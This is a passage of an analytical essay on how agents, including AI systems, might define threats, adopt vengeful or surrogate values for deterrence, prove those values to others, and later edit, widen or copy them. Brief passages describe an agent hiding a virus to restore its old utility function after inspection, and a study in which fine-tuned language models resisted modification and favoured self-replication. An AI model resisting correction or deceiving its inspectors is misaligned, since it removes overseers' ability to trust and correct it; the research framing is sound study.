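Harry Frankfurt objected on other grounds to using the expected course of events as the baseline. The handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. This leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which removes the proposer's own contribution to the situation. David Zimmerman's test is similar. If an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance, the offer is coercive when the employer has prevented anyone from building boats, because the islander might have done better without that interference. Joan McGregor looked at bargaining power instead of baselines. By her test, a town's only pharmacist coerces a dying patient if he uses her dependence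 on him to overcharge her.

### Strikes, boycotts and lawful action

These tests give different results for ordinary disputes. In one case, workers whose contract currently allows a strike say they will strike unless they get a raise. In another, customers say they will stop buying from a shop unless it changes its hiring policy. In a third, a neighbour says he will sue unless Alice pays for a wall she damaged. In a fourth, adapted from Kiener, someone who knows of a crime Alice committed says he will report it unless she enrols in his clinical trial. The table shows whether each counts as a threat by the statistical baseline, the moral baseline and Schelling's criterion.

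| Proposal | Worse than what usually happens? | Worse than the recipient has a right to? | Would the speaker rather not do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 of the $100, or no deal | Yes, where equal splits are usual | Only if she has a right to a fair split | Yes, unless he has a better offer |
| $50 of the $100, or no deal | No | No | Yes, unless he has a better offer |
| $3.95, or no latte | No | No | No, if others would start to haggle |
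| A raise, or a strike | Yes, where strikes are rare | No | Yes, since strikers lose pay |
| A new hiring policy, or a boycott | Yes | No | Yes, if they like the shop |
| Repair costs, or a lawsuit | No, if such neighbours usually sue | No | No, if suing would pay |
| Joining the trial, or a report to the police | Yes, if he would have kept quiet | No | Yes, if reporting is any trouble |
| A kickback, or no medicine | No, where kickbacks are usual | Yes | No, if withholding it is no trouble |

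Under the stated conditions, all three tests give the same answer only for the latte and the lawsuit. An agent that defined a threat by comparison with what it expected to happen would resist strikers and pay corrupt pharmacists.

Whether a threatened act is lawful doesn't seem to settle whether the threat is acceptable. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) gives two examples of threats to do something lawful that seem acceptable. A coach may threaten to make players run laps if they are late, and a prosecutor may normally induce a guilty plea by threatening to indict the defendant for other crimes she has good reason to think the defendant committed. But reporting a crime is lawful too, and threatening to report someone's crime unless they join a trial looks like blackmail. Kiener notes that, to handle such cases, some defenders of the moral baseline also count a proposal as illegitimate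 if it unduly connects a permissible act to the demand. The law article *Truth and Consequences* (1993) similarly denies that people always have a right to threaten what they are free to do. Unless Alice exempts all threats to do something lawful, which would leave her open to this kind of blackmail, she needs a view on which connections are undue.

The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion relative to a default, which is what would have happened without the threat. The victim ends up worse off than the default if he surrenders, and also if he resists and the extorter carries out the threat, which the extorter would rather not do. The post notes that, depending on the default, many boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion. Under such a default, a shopkeeper who had made himself averse to giving in to extortion would have held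 out against the boycotts.

### What each error costs

Suppose Alice's definition is too wide. She treats any demand for more than half of the $100 as a threat, and she would rather lose any sum at stake than give in. Bob can get $60 elsewhere, so he asks her for $65. She refuses and loses the $35 she would have kept. If she has a taste for revenge instead, she may also spend $4 to make him lose $20, although he has only told her his price. An aversion to giving in only causes lost trades, whereas a taste for revenge also harms people who merely bargained hard. If Bob has the same taste, he may see her retaliation as the first wrong and retaliate in turn.

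If Alice's definition of a threat is too narrow, Bob can get around it. Suppose she uses the expected course of events as her baseline. Bob breaks a piece of her fence every week, without comment, until she expects it, and then proposes to stop for a fee. Since the damage would otherwise have continued, her definition counts this as an offer, like the slave owner's. Zimmerman's comparison would remove Bob's interference from the baseline, but to use it Alice must find out who has been breaking the fence.

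Bob can also attribute the harm to someone else. *extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of a negotiator who says he is content but isn't sure he can control his army once it arrives. Another says he needs a concession because his president is crazy. Each claims to be helping the other side avoid something that will happen by default. If Alice exempts warnings from her definition of a threat, people who would have threatened her have an incentive to send warnings instead.

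Wertheimer's second condition creates a different gap. If Alice reacts only when she has no reasonable choice but to comply, Bob can keep each threat small enough that she could reasonably refuse. Ten threats for $100 each could bring him as much as one threat for $1,000.

### How others can use the boundary

A fixed boundary also affects what honest bargainers ask for. If Alice treats demands above $75 as threats and accepts anything up to that, Bob will ask for $75 even if he would otherwise have settled for $60. She could keep the boundary secret, but then people may cross it by accident, and those who mean harm cannot tell what she will punish.

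A third party can use Alice's retaliation to hurt Bob. Suppose Alice's retaliation makes Bob lose 20, and his competitor Carol gains 8 whenever that happens. Carol would then accept a loss of up to 8 to provoke it. She might forge a threat in Bob's name, though Alice can guard against forgery by checking where messages come from. Carol can also get Bob to deliver a real ultimatum by telling him that Alice respects people who spell out what will happen if she refuses. Alice then correctly classifies his message as a threat and retaliates. She loses 4, Bob loses 20, and Carol gains 8 without having threatened anyone.

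A better definition of a threat would not prevent this, because Bob really did make one. Alice would have to ask who benefits from her response, and a desire for revenge gives her little reason to ask. When λ is 0.3, retaliating leaves her 2 better off by her new values. The publicity that deters Bob from threatening her also lets Carol learn how to use her. An aversion to giving in is less useful to Carol, who could use the same trick to spoil a deal between Alice and Bob but not to get Alice to attack him.

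### A value that stays dormant

Baumann suggests keeping an added value dormant until a threat triggers it, so that it does not interfere with ordinary choices. In his example, Alice would mind a platinum sphere that someone made as the result of a threat but be indifferent to one that occurred naturally.

The design needs a mechanism that detects serious threats. Baumann acknowledges that telling them from positive-sum trade, in which both sides gain, is "quite difficult". He suggests that learning to detect them reliably may be critical to preventing worst-case outcomes from AI. Building the detector raises all the disagreements in the table again. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested such a detection step in language models, as a later section describes.

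Even a fairly accurate detector may flag more ordinary offers than threats. Suppose that 2 in every 100 proposals Alice receives are threats, and that the detector flags 95 per cent of threats and 5 per cent of offers. Out of 100 proposals, it will on average flag 1.9 threats and 4.9 offers, so about 72 per cent of the proposals it flags are offers. If her reputation then reduces threats to 2 in every 1,000 proposals, that share rises to 96 per cent. Deterring threats therefore increases the share of her reactions that fall on innocent people, though she may still have fewer bad encounters overall.

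The harm from mistaking an offer for a threat depends on which dormant value the mistake activates. A surrogate goal would make Alice care about platinum spheres for a while, which hardly affects an ordinary trade, but a desire for revenge would make her turn on a trading partner. Dormancy therefore suits surrogate goals much better than hostile values.

An agent that controls its own trigger may want to disable it once it receives a demand. Baumann thinks an agent still following its initial goals seems to have no incentive to remove the trigger, which is plausible before anyone makes a demand. In the earlier example, though, Bob can destroy Alice's $10,000 and demands $1,000. If she is sure he would do it, paying saves her $9,000. She still has her old values when she receives the demand, and by those values she would rather pay than become someone who refuses. If she can switch the trigger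 off, or label the demand an offer, she will, and Bob can foresee this. The trigger deters him only if it works whether she likes it or not, but then she cannot overrule it when it misfires.

### Whether a more capable agent would do better

Many of these errors come from missing information. A more capable agent could find out who has been breaking the fence, whether Bob has another buyer, and whether Carol arranged the quarrel. It would also know more about what usually happens when someone refuses. Some of this advantage would disappear if Bob became more capable too, since he could test many wordings against a copy of the detector and use one that passed.

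Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Garnett accepts that the two pharmacists will always differ in some non-moral way, such as their terms of employment, but argues that the difference matters only because of the rights that go with it. An agent could know everything about a strike and still have to decide whether the workers had a right to stop work. Philosophers who agree that the baseline should be moral still disagree about what belongs in it. Zimmerman observes in *Coercive Wage Offers* that some would object to Nozick relying only on prior rights and would include what maximises utility. Garnett thinks the word "coercion" covers two ideas, a wrong done to someone and the badness of living under another's will, so a fair penalty for drunk driving can be coercive in the second sense but not the first.

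Alice might try to avoid the moral question by asking whether she would be better off if the other party had known in advance that she refuses such proposals. The robber would have stayed away, so his demand is a threat. Alice would have gone without her latte, so the barista's proposal is an offer. The test classifies these cases correctly but fails when Alice and Bob divide the $100. If Bob had known that Alice never gives up $80, he would have asked for less, so his demand for $80 counts as a threat. But if he had known that she never gives up more than $20, he would have settled for $20, so his request for $50 also counts as a threat. If Bob applies the same test to her, each will conclude that the other is the blackmailer, and neither will have made an error that greater intelligence would correct.

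People could settle on a default by convention, without discovering the right one. *extortion and trade negotiations* argues that picking some default matters more than picking exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. More capable agents might be better at agreeing on a default, but different defaults would still benefit different agents. In the post's example of a pay dispute, the union takes the company's long-standing policy of decent pay as the default, while management says that the default is a profitable company and that its industry is in decline. If both sides had made themselves hostile to extortion before agreeing on a default, the union would treat the pay cut as extortion, and management would treat the strike the same way.

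## Why a deterrent disposition may need to be broad

If Alice could define a threat perfectly, her taste for revenge would not affect her ordinary dealings. But then the people she wants to deter could not notice it. Until somebody robbed her, she would behave exactly as she did before, and a thief who assumed she had not changed would still rob her.

### Credibility against non-interference

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a tension between credibility and non-interference. The argument also applies to other values that an agent adds for their effect on others. Observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. An agent that often goes out of its way to avoid death gives them good evidence that it cares about survival. If it never gives up anything for its new value, they will believe it has its old goals but doubt that it has the new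 one.

Baumann concludes that an agent can't have both credibility and non-interference where behaviour is a main source of evidence about values. The agent can gain some credibility by spending resources on the new value when nobody is threatening it, but non-interference was meant to avoid that waste.

Successful deterrence makes the problem worse, because a thief who stays away gives Alice no chance to show what she would have done. Others then have to judge her by her conduct elsewhere. In a much larger-scale example from Miller and colleagues, an AI system that had become the most powerful agent in the solar system might still expect to meet its equals one day, and might think they would infer something about its values from how it had treated life on Earth.

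### What Bob learns from a small slight

Bob leaves Alice alone only if he thinks the chance that she will retaliate is above one half. Suppose he knows that one agent in five is vengeful and that vengeful agents always retaliate against theft. He knows nothing else about Alice, so his estimate is 0.2. Taking the 10 would then gain him 10 − (20 × 0.2) = 6 on average, so he takes it. Watching her trade and keep appointments for a year first would not change his estimate if vengeful agents do these things just as other people do.

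Now suppose that 90 per cent of vengeful agents visibly punish small slights, such as someone pushing ahead of them in a queue, and that 10 per cent of other agents do. Bob sees Alice punish such a slight. Out of every 100 agents, 20 are vengeful and 18 of those would punish it, as would 8 of the other 80. Vengeful agents therefore make up 18 of the 26 who punish, so Bob's estimate of the probability that Alice is vengeful rises to about 0.69. Taking the 10 would now lose him 3.8 on average, so he leaves her alone.

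If Alice lost 1 by punishing the slight but saved 10 as a result, she came out ahead by her old values, even though the slight itself was not worth punishing. The punishment counts as spillover, since she did not adopt the value to deal with queues, but it need not be value drift. If she had worked all this out in advance, she would have wanted her taste for revenge to cover slights as well as thefts. The person who pushed into the queue is still harmed for the sake of her credibility with Bob, and gets no benefit from it.

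Once Bob expects vengeful agents to punish slights, he also treats Alice's restraint as evidence that she isn't vengeful. Only 2 of the 20 vengeful agents would let a slight pass, compared with 72 of the other 80, so if he sees her do nothing, his estimate that she is vengeful falls from 0.2 to 2 in 74, or about 0.03. If Alice cares only about theft, she is therefore less credible after ignoring a slight than she was before it. Punishing the next slight only brings his estimate back to 0.2, assuming that each response is independent evidence.

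Miller and colleagues describe the same pressure with an imaginary spell that forces a person to tell the truth. If everyone could cast it on themselves before a first date or a criminal trial, anyone who didn't would look less honest than they do now.

This depends on Bob seeing a link between slights and thefts. To raise his probability that Alice is vengeful from 0.2 to 0.5, a piece of evidence has to be at least four times as likely to come from a vengeful agent as from anyone else. In the example, a vengeful agent is nine times as likely as anyone else to punish a slight. If Bob thought that people who make scenes in queues were no more likely than others to avenge a theft, Alice would gain nothing by making a scene.

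### The cost of being hard to imitate

An agent that doesn't want revenge would also like Bob to leave it alone, and it can punish a slight to appear vengeful. If 30 per cent of such agents do this rather than 10 per cent, seeing Alice punish one slight raises Bob's estimate that she is vengeful to only 0.43, and he still takes the 10. She has to punish two slights to raise it to 0.69. The more others imitate vengeful agents, the more often a vengeful agent has to punish to stand out.

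Imitation could remove the benefit altogether. An ordinary agent who expects to lose 10 to a thief will pay up to 10 to look vengeful, so a display has to cost more than 10 to keep imitators out. Once Alice is vengeful, she may be willing to pay 12 for it, because by her old values a robbery followed by revenge would lose her 14. But if she had never changed, she would have lost only 10. So with a single thief, and imitators who can stage the same display at the same cost, convincing Bob through conduct costs more than the protection is worth.

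If Alice wants to punish slights, she will do it even when she believes nobody is watching, whereas someone who punishes only for show won't bother. Bob can therefore tell them apart if he learns what they do in private, and he should give more weight to reports from people Alice never expected to talk. Her taste for revenge is most convincing when she acts on it even though it brings her no strategic gain. Honour cultures, which a later section discusses, may work partly in this way.

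The value also has to be real for this to work. A narrowly vengeful Alice could punish slights in public as a tactic, but in private she would behave like the imitators. If Bob has good private information, only a value that covers slights will give him the evidence he wants.

### When a distorted preference pays

Economists have studied the more general question of when an agent gets a higher actual payoff by maximising something else. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) consider two players who each choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much to produce. Each player maximises her actual payoff plus a distortion, which might represent altruism, spite or overconfidence. The distortion can have any strength, positive or negative, and at zero she maximises only her actual payoff. In the main model, players can see each other's distortions.

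Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every such game, and for almost every family of distortions, a player whose opponent has no distortion does better with some degree of distortion than with none. The distortions also will not die out in a population where types with higher actual payoffs spread.

The proof separates two effects of a slight distortion. First, it moves the player slightly away from her best action, which reduces her payoff by almost nothing because payoffs are nearly flat around a maximum. Second, it makes her opponent act differently. He was not choosing his action for her benefit, so even a small change in it usually matters to her. If the change hurts her, a distortion of the opposite sign will help. Heifetz and colleagues note that a little spite is therefore harmful to a player wherever a little altruism would benefit her, and vice versa.

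This matters a good deal for an agent that takes the same disposition into many games. In one example, a player who produces *x* while her opponent produces *y* gets (*a* − *by* − *x*)*x*. The players are rivals if *b* is positive, since each one's output lowers the other's return, and closer to partners if *b* is negative. Suppose that *a* is 28 and *b* is 0.8 in one game, and that *a* is 12 and *b* is −0.8 in another, so that ordinary players earn 100 each in both. Suppose also that Alice values each outcome at her own earnings minus 0.3 for each unit Bob earns, and that Bob knows this.

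| | Alice produces | Bob produces | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either game, no spite | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rivals, Alice spiteful | 11.4 | 9.5 | 103.1 | 89.5 |
| Partners, Alice spiteful | 8.6 | 9.5 | 94.4 | 89.5 |

When Alice and Bob are rivals, she produces more to hurt him, and he cuts back, which helps her. When they are partners, she produces less to hurt him, and he cuts back again, which hurts her because she needs his output. She gains 3.1 from spite in the first game and loses 5.6 in the second, so the same level of spite in both benefits her overall only if she has more than about 1.8 rivals for every partner. She would do better to be spiteful only towards rivals. The theorem explains why an agent might want a distorted preference in a given game, but not why it would carry that preference into the next one.

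It also does not cover the base game, where Bob either takes the 10 or leaves it. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their reasoning about small changes fails when players have only a few separate options, because a slight distortion may then change nobody's choice. Alice's weight on revenge likewise has no effect until it passes 0.2.

### What happens when nobody can see the preference

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) focuses on whether individuals can observe each other's preferences. In its model, randomly paired individuals play a two-person game. Each individual's preferences determine how she acts, while her actual payoffs determine how well her type survives. She may observe her opponent's preferences perfectly, not at all, or with some probability in between.

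Dekel and colleagues find that if nobody can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could raise her actual payoff by changing only her own behavior. A population of secret avengers fails this test if thefts occur, because an avenger who has been robbed would gain 4 by letting the thief go.

If everyone can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. A population whose members waste resources on hurting one another will therefore not last, even though they can see and allow for each other's hostility. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains how newcomers can displace such a population. The newcomers behave like existing members when they meet one, but play an efficient action among themselves.

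The same paper adds that some strategies take an agent more effort to learn and carry out than others, which may affect which ones survive. A precise limit on when to retaliate may add to that effort, because Alice has to work out each time whether it applies. "Hit back at anyone who crosses me" is easier to learn and follow than a rule with exceptions for strikers, baristas and honest mistakes. An evolutionary process could therefore produce a broad disposition because it takes less effort, even if a narrow one would serve the agent better.

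In a version of their production example, Heifetz and colleagues find that distortions survive even when each player sees the other's distortion with some bounded random error. They report similar results when players cannot see each other's preferences in some fraction of their encounters. But in these models, Bob can see what Alice values without her sacrificing anything to show him, so the models leave out the sacrifice that makes breadth necessary in the queue example.

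### One rule for many games

The economist Robert Aumann contrasted two kinds of agent in *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008). An act-rational agent chooses the best action in each situation, while a rule-rational agent follows a rule that does well on average over many situations, even where another action would do better. Rules of thumb save effort, and Heller and Winter argue in *Rule Rationality* (2015) that they also work as commitments when other people can see them.

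The model starts with a finite set of two-player games and the probability of each. Each player first sorts the games into groups, and then chance picks a game. Each player sees how the other has sorted the games and which of her own groups this game belongs to, and then acts. She must act the same way in every game in a group, even if she knows that the games differ.

Heller and Winter illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, each equally likely.

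| | Both cooperate | Defects alone | Cooperates alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 each | 9.5 | 0 | 1 each |
| Stag hunt | 9 each | 8.5 | 0 | 1 each |

Players who tell the games apart will defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting there always scores at least half a point more. Even if they cooperate in the stag hunt, they average at most 5. A player who treats the two games as one has no reason to defect, because she would gain half a point in the prisoner's dilemma but lose half a point in the stag hunt. If both players treat the games as one, they cooperate throughout and get 9 each. If either starts to distinguish the games, the other sees it and stops cooperating in both.

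Alice could use such a rule to deter theft without any desire for revenge. Suppose that retaliating costs her 4, and that in half of the cases where Bob could take 10 from her, it also gets her the 10 back. She then gains 6 by retaliating in those cases and loses 4 in the rest. If she judges each theft separately, she retaliates only when she can recover her property, so Bob steals only what she can't recover. If she instead judges a single rule for all thefts, retaliating gains her 1 on average, so she always retaliates. Bob can see this, so he steals nothing.

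She must keep to the rule even when she could easily check what kind of theft she is dealing with. Once Bob has taken something she can't recover, checking would save her 4. But her refusal to check deters him only if he believes she will keep to it. Heller and Winter give the example of a used-car seller who says that, as a matter of principle, he never bargains. A buyer who believes him stops trying to find out how badly he needs the money. Heller and Winter accept that people can make such claims dishonestly, but argue that a genuine principle will always be more credible.

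Another example in their paper is a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors and can start a price war against each one that enters its market. It has no reason to fight the last, since nobody remains to be deterred. The next to last can work this out and enters, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, so a monopolist that judges each case separately never fights. One that ignores how many competitors are left can fight all of them, provided that at each stage more competitors are likely enough to follow. To deter the others, it must be willing to fight even the last competitor, though doing so achieves nothing.

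Heller and Winter also consider games in which a player would gain by committing herself before her opponent moves. They prove that, for any such game, others can be added so that treating every game separately is no longer stable. The added games are common, and in them the action she would like to commit to is the right one anyway. If she groups the rare game with these and treats them all alike, her commitment in the rare game becomes credible. This suggests that Alice's deterrent should cover both her rare need to retaliate and something she does often and for good reason, such as always enforcing her contracts. A disposition that is broad in this way may do her almost no harm in ordinary life, whereas she loses something each time she punishes a queue-jumper.

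In the model, the commitment disappears if opponents cannot observe how a player sorts the games, and only act-rational behaviour remains. In games where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, a broad rule brings no extra payoff on average, and it stops being stable if the opponent has even a tiny chance of not observing it. If every game has an outcome that is best for both players, the players do best by telling the games apart.

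A broad disposition can also make people kinder, as the broad rule does for both players in the prisoner's dilemma example. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2024) compares players who lump different payoffs together with players in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When all players lump payoffs together, they treat one another better than the Nash players do, at least in games where raising one's action consistently helps the other player or consistently harms him. Alice's need to be believed pushes her towards a broad disposition, but that disposition could be a general habit of keeping her word.

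### Carry-over in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people carry strategies from one game into another. In a 2012 study by Grimm and Mengel, which Heller and Winter describe, subjects played 100 rounds, each with a game drawn at random from a small set. When the set was not too simple, what subjects learned in one game clearly affected how they played the others. The results are consistent with a model in which some people sort games into coarse categories and respond to the average game in each. The categories depended partly on how the experimenters labelled the actions. Heller and Winter cite related findings by Huck and colleagues (2011) and Bednar and colleagues (2012).

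The effect of labels is evidence against reading this as a finely tuned commitment. A label does not change anyone's payoffs, so a subject who carries a strategy over because two buttons have the same name is probably saving effort. This would matter to Alice if she learned her disposition through experience, because it might then spread based on superficial similarities that her earlier self would not have chosen. It is weaker evidence that her values would spread, because someone who plays a familiar strategy in an unfamiliar game may not have acquired any new values, and may drop the strategy once they notice the difference.

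Heller and Winter also point to behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, which responders almost always accept, and acceptance falls as offers shrink. A responder who cares only about money has no reason to reject a low offer in a single encounter, but rejection makes sense as part of a rule that also covers longer negotiations, where the responder can make a counteroffer. Experiments on the monopolist's problem also roughly fit the theory, since subjects playing the monopolist fight in most rounds.

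These results are consistent with people following broad rules, but they don't show that people adopt those rules for the sake of commitment. A responder who dislikes unfairness would reject the same offers even if she had never been in a longer negotiation. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary which other games subjects play, or whether opponents can see how subjects sort the games, and check whether rejections change.

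Other findings bear on how much Alice has to do to be believed. In a 1991 comparison of ultimatum games in several countries, Roth and colleagues found that responders in Israel and Japan accepted substantially lower offers than those in Slovenia and the United States. Proposers seemed to know what to expect from people in their own country. If Bob knows that most people where Alice lives are vengeful, she may not need to punish anyone to deter him. In a 2014 study by Israel and colleagues, observers who watched 30 seconds of conversation before a game predicted the players' choices better than chance. That may still be far from enough for Alice. If Bob thinks the probability that she is vengeful is 0.2, a cue that is one and a half times as likely from a vengeful agent as from a non-vengeful one raises it to only 0.27.

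### Proving a narrow value

An agent that can show its code may not need to reveal its values through its conduct. Baumann proposes resolving the tension by building advanced AI systems whose goals, including surrogate goals, are transparent to everyone. He also suggests that a threatener might run a faithful simulation of the other party to check that it had really changed its values. Alice could then leave queue-jumpers alone, and Bob could still read in her code what she would do to a thief.

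The proof does not have to be perfect. Suppose an inspection passes every vengeful agent but also passes some of the others by mistake. If Bob initially puts the probability that Alice is vengeful at 0.2, a pass will deter him as long as the inspection wrongly passes fewer than one in four of the others. If it wrongly passes one in ten, a pass raises his estimate to 0.71, a little higher than if he had watched Alice punish a slight.

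Bob needs to know that the program he inspects is the one that will decide what Alice does. If she runs several copies, or can hand the decision to another program, he has to check those too. Even if he finds a term in her utility function that rewards revenge, he must also know that she will recognise his plan as theft, that the reward will outweigh what she loses by retaliating when the time comes, and that she will be able to retaliate.

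Bob could answer several of these questions at once by robbing a simulated Alice and watching what she does. But if she can tell that she is in a simulation, she has a reason to retaliate there whether or not she would in reality. He can learn from the test only if she can't distinguish it from an actual robbery.

The proof also has to cover the period between the inspection and the theft. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that really changes its utility function but first hides a virus near its code, which later restores the old one. The changed agent would not want its old utility function back, so it would spend resources looking for the virus. Other agents would also worry about a hidden virus, so they would trust the change less.

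Openness can also have disadvantages. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If attackers know the agent cannot lie, it will announce its strength whenever the castle is strong, so they can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Similarly, if vengeful agents can easily prove that they are vengeful, thieves will target those who offer no proof. A thief who can read Alice's code will also see exactly what her scope condition leaves out. If her taste for revenge is barely strong enough to deter him, he will see that too, and he can make retaliation slightly worse for her.

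Proving that a value is narrow is harder than proving that it exists. To deter Bob, Alice has to show how she will respond to one kind of act. Her trading partners want to know that she won't turn on them over a hard bargain or a late delivery, so they need assurance about every situation in which they might deal with her. A few convincing simulations of a robbery would satisfy Bob, but her partners would learn very little from them. If Alice can prove that she would avenge a robbery but not that she would ignore lesser offenses, she avoids having to punish slights, but cautious partners may still treat her as someone who would.

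## What the changed agent does to its own values next

Even if Alice proves what she values today, her partners learn little about what she will value next year, because she has already edited her values once and can do it again. Next time, she will judge the proposed change by values that include a desire for revenge.

### The case for confinement

Alice's original values are U1, and her values after the change are U2. In the reward form, U2 is U1 plus 0.3 for each unit of harm she does to someone who has wronged her. The scope condition, "who has wronged her", is as much a part of U2 as the 0.3. So if goal-content integrity gives Alice a reason to keep her goals, it also gives her a reason to keep this condition.

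Suppose Alice considers deleting the scope condition, so that she would enjoy harming anyone. Her future self would then give up 4 to make a stranger lose 20 whenever it could, because it would value the harm at 6. Alice does not yet value harm to strangers, so by U2 each attack is a loss of 4. If she expects ten attacks, she would lose 40 by deleting the condition. A narrowly vengeful agent therefore has no direct reason to become broadly vengeful.

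*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this argument by comparing three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then, so it does best to adopt one that gives every outcome the maximum score. An ignorant agent does not foresee that rewriting itself will change how it acts, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent foresees the change in its behaviour and scores the results by its present utility function. The paper proves that a realistic agent which optimises perfectly will only change itself in ways that leave its actions just as good by its original values. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier, weaker result of the same kind.

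The proof assumes that the agent's changes to itself do not affect what it observes. Everitt and colleagues call this "mainly a technical assumption", but it excludes Alice's situation. If Bob could not react to her values, a taste for revenge would not have deterred him and she would have had no reason to add one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats such situations as exceptions to goal preservation, such as when an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts. Other people may react to Alice's next change too, in which case the assumption would fail again.

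The scope condition also protects strangers less than it seems to. It limits what Alice enjoys but gives her no reason to care about anyone outside it, because U2 assigns a stranger's injury a value of zero. Her only reason to keep the condition is that without it her future self would waste 40 on ten attacks, so she would give it up for anything worth more than 40 to her. If better weapons reduced her loss per attack to 0.5, anything worth more than 5 would be enough. She would require much more if she had cared about strangers to begin with. If each unit they lost mattered 0.5 to her, the ten attacks would lose her 140 instead of 40.

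### Removing the term

Suppose deterrence has worked so well that only accidental thefts remain, and Alice has a 10% chance of suffering one and losing 10. Under U1, she should now delete her taste for revenge if she can do it secretly, because she would save the 4 she spends on retaliating after a theft, or 0.4 on average. Under U2, she should keep it, because revenge raises her utility after a theft from −10 to −8 in the reward form, and from −15 to −14 in the penalty form with μ at 5.

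The added value therefore gives her a reason to keep it, but a weak one, worth 0.2 to her on average in the reward form and 0.1 in the penalty form. While Bob is watching, she has a much stronger reason, since he would take the 10 if he saw her delete it. Once people like Bob have gone, a partner who dislikes vengeful people could persuade her to give it up by offering a contract worth 1.

If a thief escaped, a hedonistic Alice would delete her penalty for unavenged wrongs, because doing so would make her feel better. The realistic Alice would keep it, because by her present values the wrong would still be unavenged.

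An agent whose motives are a collection of impulses might remove one for another reason. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, also from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that is curious but not fond of its curiosity. It may conclude that curiosity is only a rough guide to which information is worth having, and replace it with explicit calculation. Alice could also replace a vengeful impulse with calculation, but after a theft she would then calculate that she shouldn't retaliate. If she foresaw this, she would keep the impulse for as long as she needed the deterrent.

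### Widening it

Alice can gain by widening the term if people find ways around it. Suppose Bob hires Dan, who lives beyond Alice's reach, to take the 10. Her scope condition covers only the person who took from her, so Bob is safe. She would do better by U2 if she also enjoyed harming people who pay for thefts, because Bob would then leave her alone. She makes that change, and later extends it to people who buy stolen goods and people who shelter thieves.

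Each extension protects her property, and the original Alice might have approved of them all. Reversing them is harder, because once she enjoys harming people who shelter thieves, narrowing the term again means giving up something she now values, just as removing it did. Unless someone offers her something in return for narrowing it, she will tend to keep extensions she no longer needs.

Unless its utility function is fixed, an agent could also widen its values without deciding to. *If Anyone Builds It* describes people who at first drive to a shop only for groceries but grow attached to the drive after a hundred trips. An agent with a similar psychology might punish slights to impress Bob and eventually come to enjoy it.

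### Copying it into successors

Under U2, Alice has a reason to give the revenge term to any successor that will hold something worth stealing, since Bob could otherwise rob that successor without risking revenge. A program that only does her accounts does not need the term, and adding it would only create another agent that might punish the wrong person.

A scope condition may apply to different people after it is copied, even if the wording stays the same. If it refers to people who have wronged "me", each copy will avenge thefts from itself. Two copies that quarrel over a shared budget could each decide that the other had wronged it. If the condition names Alice, the copies will avenge thefts from her but not from themselves, so Bob will rob the copies.

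She could write the condition to cover a wrong against any copy. Suppose there are ten copies and Bob takes 10 from one. In the reward form, each copy gains 2 by retaliating, so all ten do. Together they spend 40 and Bob loses 200, although a single retaliation would have deterred him. In the penalty form, once one copy has taken revenge, the others have no reason to retaliate, provided they hear of it in time.

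There is some evidence from language models that self-protection and self-copying do not depend on having a goal to protect. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on descriptions of what they are. Some versions rejected modifications to themselves and approved of their own replication more often than the original models did. This happened even when the description contained no goals or preferences. The models only chose between options in hypothetical scenarios, and the study did not test whether they would act the same way elsewhere.

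### Adding another strategic value

Once Alice has made herself vengeful, potential partners may be wary of her, and she may add a strong dislike of breaking contracts to reassure them. By U2, this is a gain if it brings in enough business. Miller and colleagues expect that competition could push agents to keep making such additions. Other things being equal, they note, a blackmailer will pick the victim who least wants costly revenge, and anyone choosing an ally will pick the one who cares most about loyalty. Someone who puts 51 per cent of her concern on not betraying friends is a better ally than someone who puts 50 per cent on it.

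Suppose a thief is going to rob the least vengeful of ten agents, who are all equally vengeful at first. With λ at 0.3, Alice counts a robbery as a loss of 8, so her one in ten chance of being robbed is an expected loss of 0.8. She can avoid it by raising λ slightly. The other nine have the same reason to raise theirs, so they all become more vengeful and none of them is any safer. In the reward form, this race stops when λ reaches about 0.7, where Alice no longer minds a robbery that she can avenge. In the penalty form, she always minds being robbed, so the main limit on the race is the growing harm from punishing the wrong people.

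Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case in which many machines with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive. A small disadvantage is fatal, and the machines can't agree to compete less. They argue that every survivor in this case will have given up nearly all its original goals in favour of values that influence other agents. They don't conclude that all the survivors must be hostile, because aggressive and passive agents can both persist if aggressive ones do well against passive ones but badly against each other.

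### How paperclips became undesirable

A series of changes can end badly even if the agent chooses each one freely. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a machine that values only paperclips forms an alliance with one that values only thumbtacks. Both change their values to weight the two products equally so that they can trust each other. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third machine that likes thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values, and they agree.

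Let P be the number of paperclips and T the number of thumbtacks. The first machine starts with U1 = P, changes to U2 = ½P + ½T, and ends with U3 = T − P. The table lists possible results.

| Outcome | P | T | By U1 | By U2 | By U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
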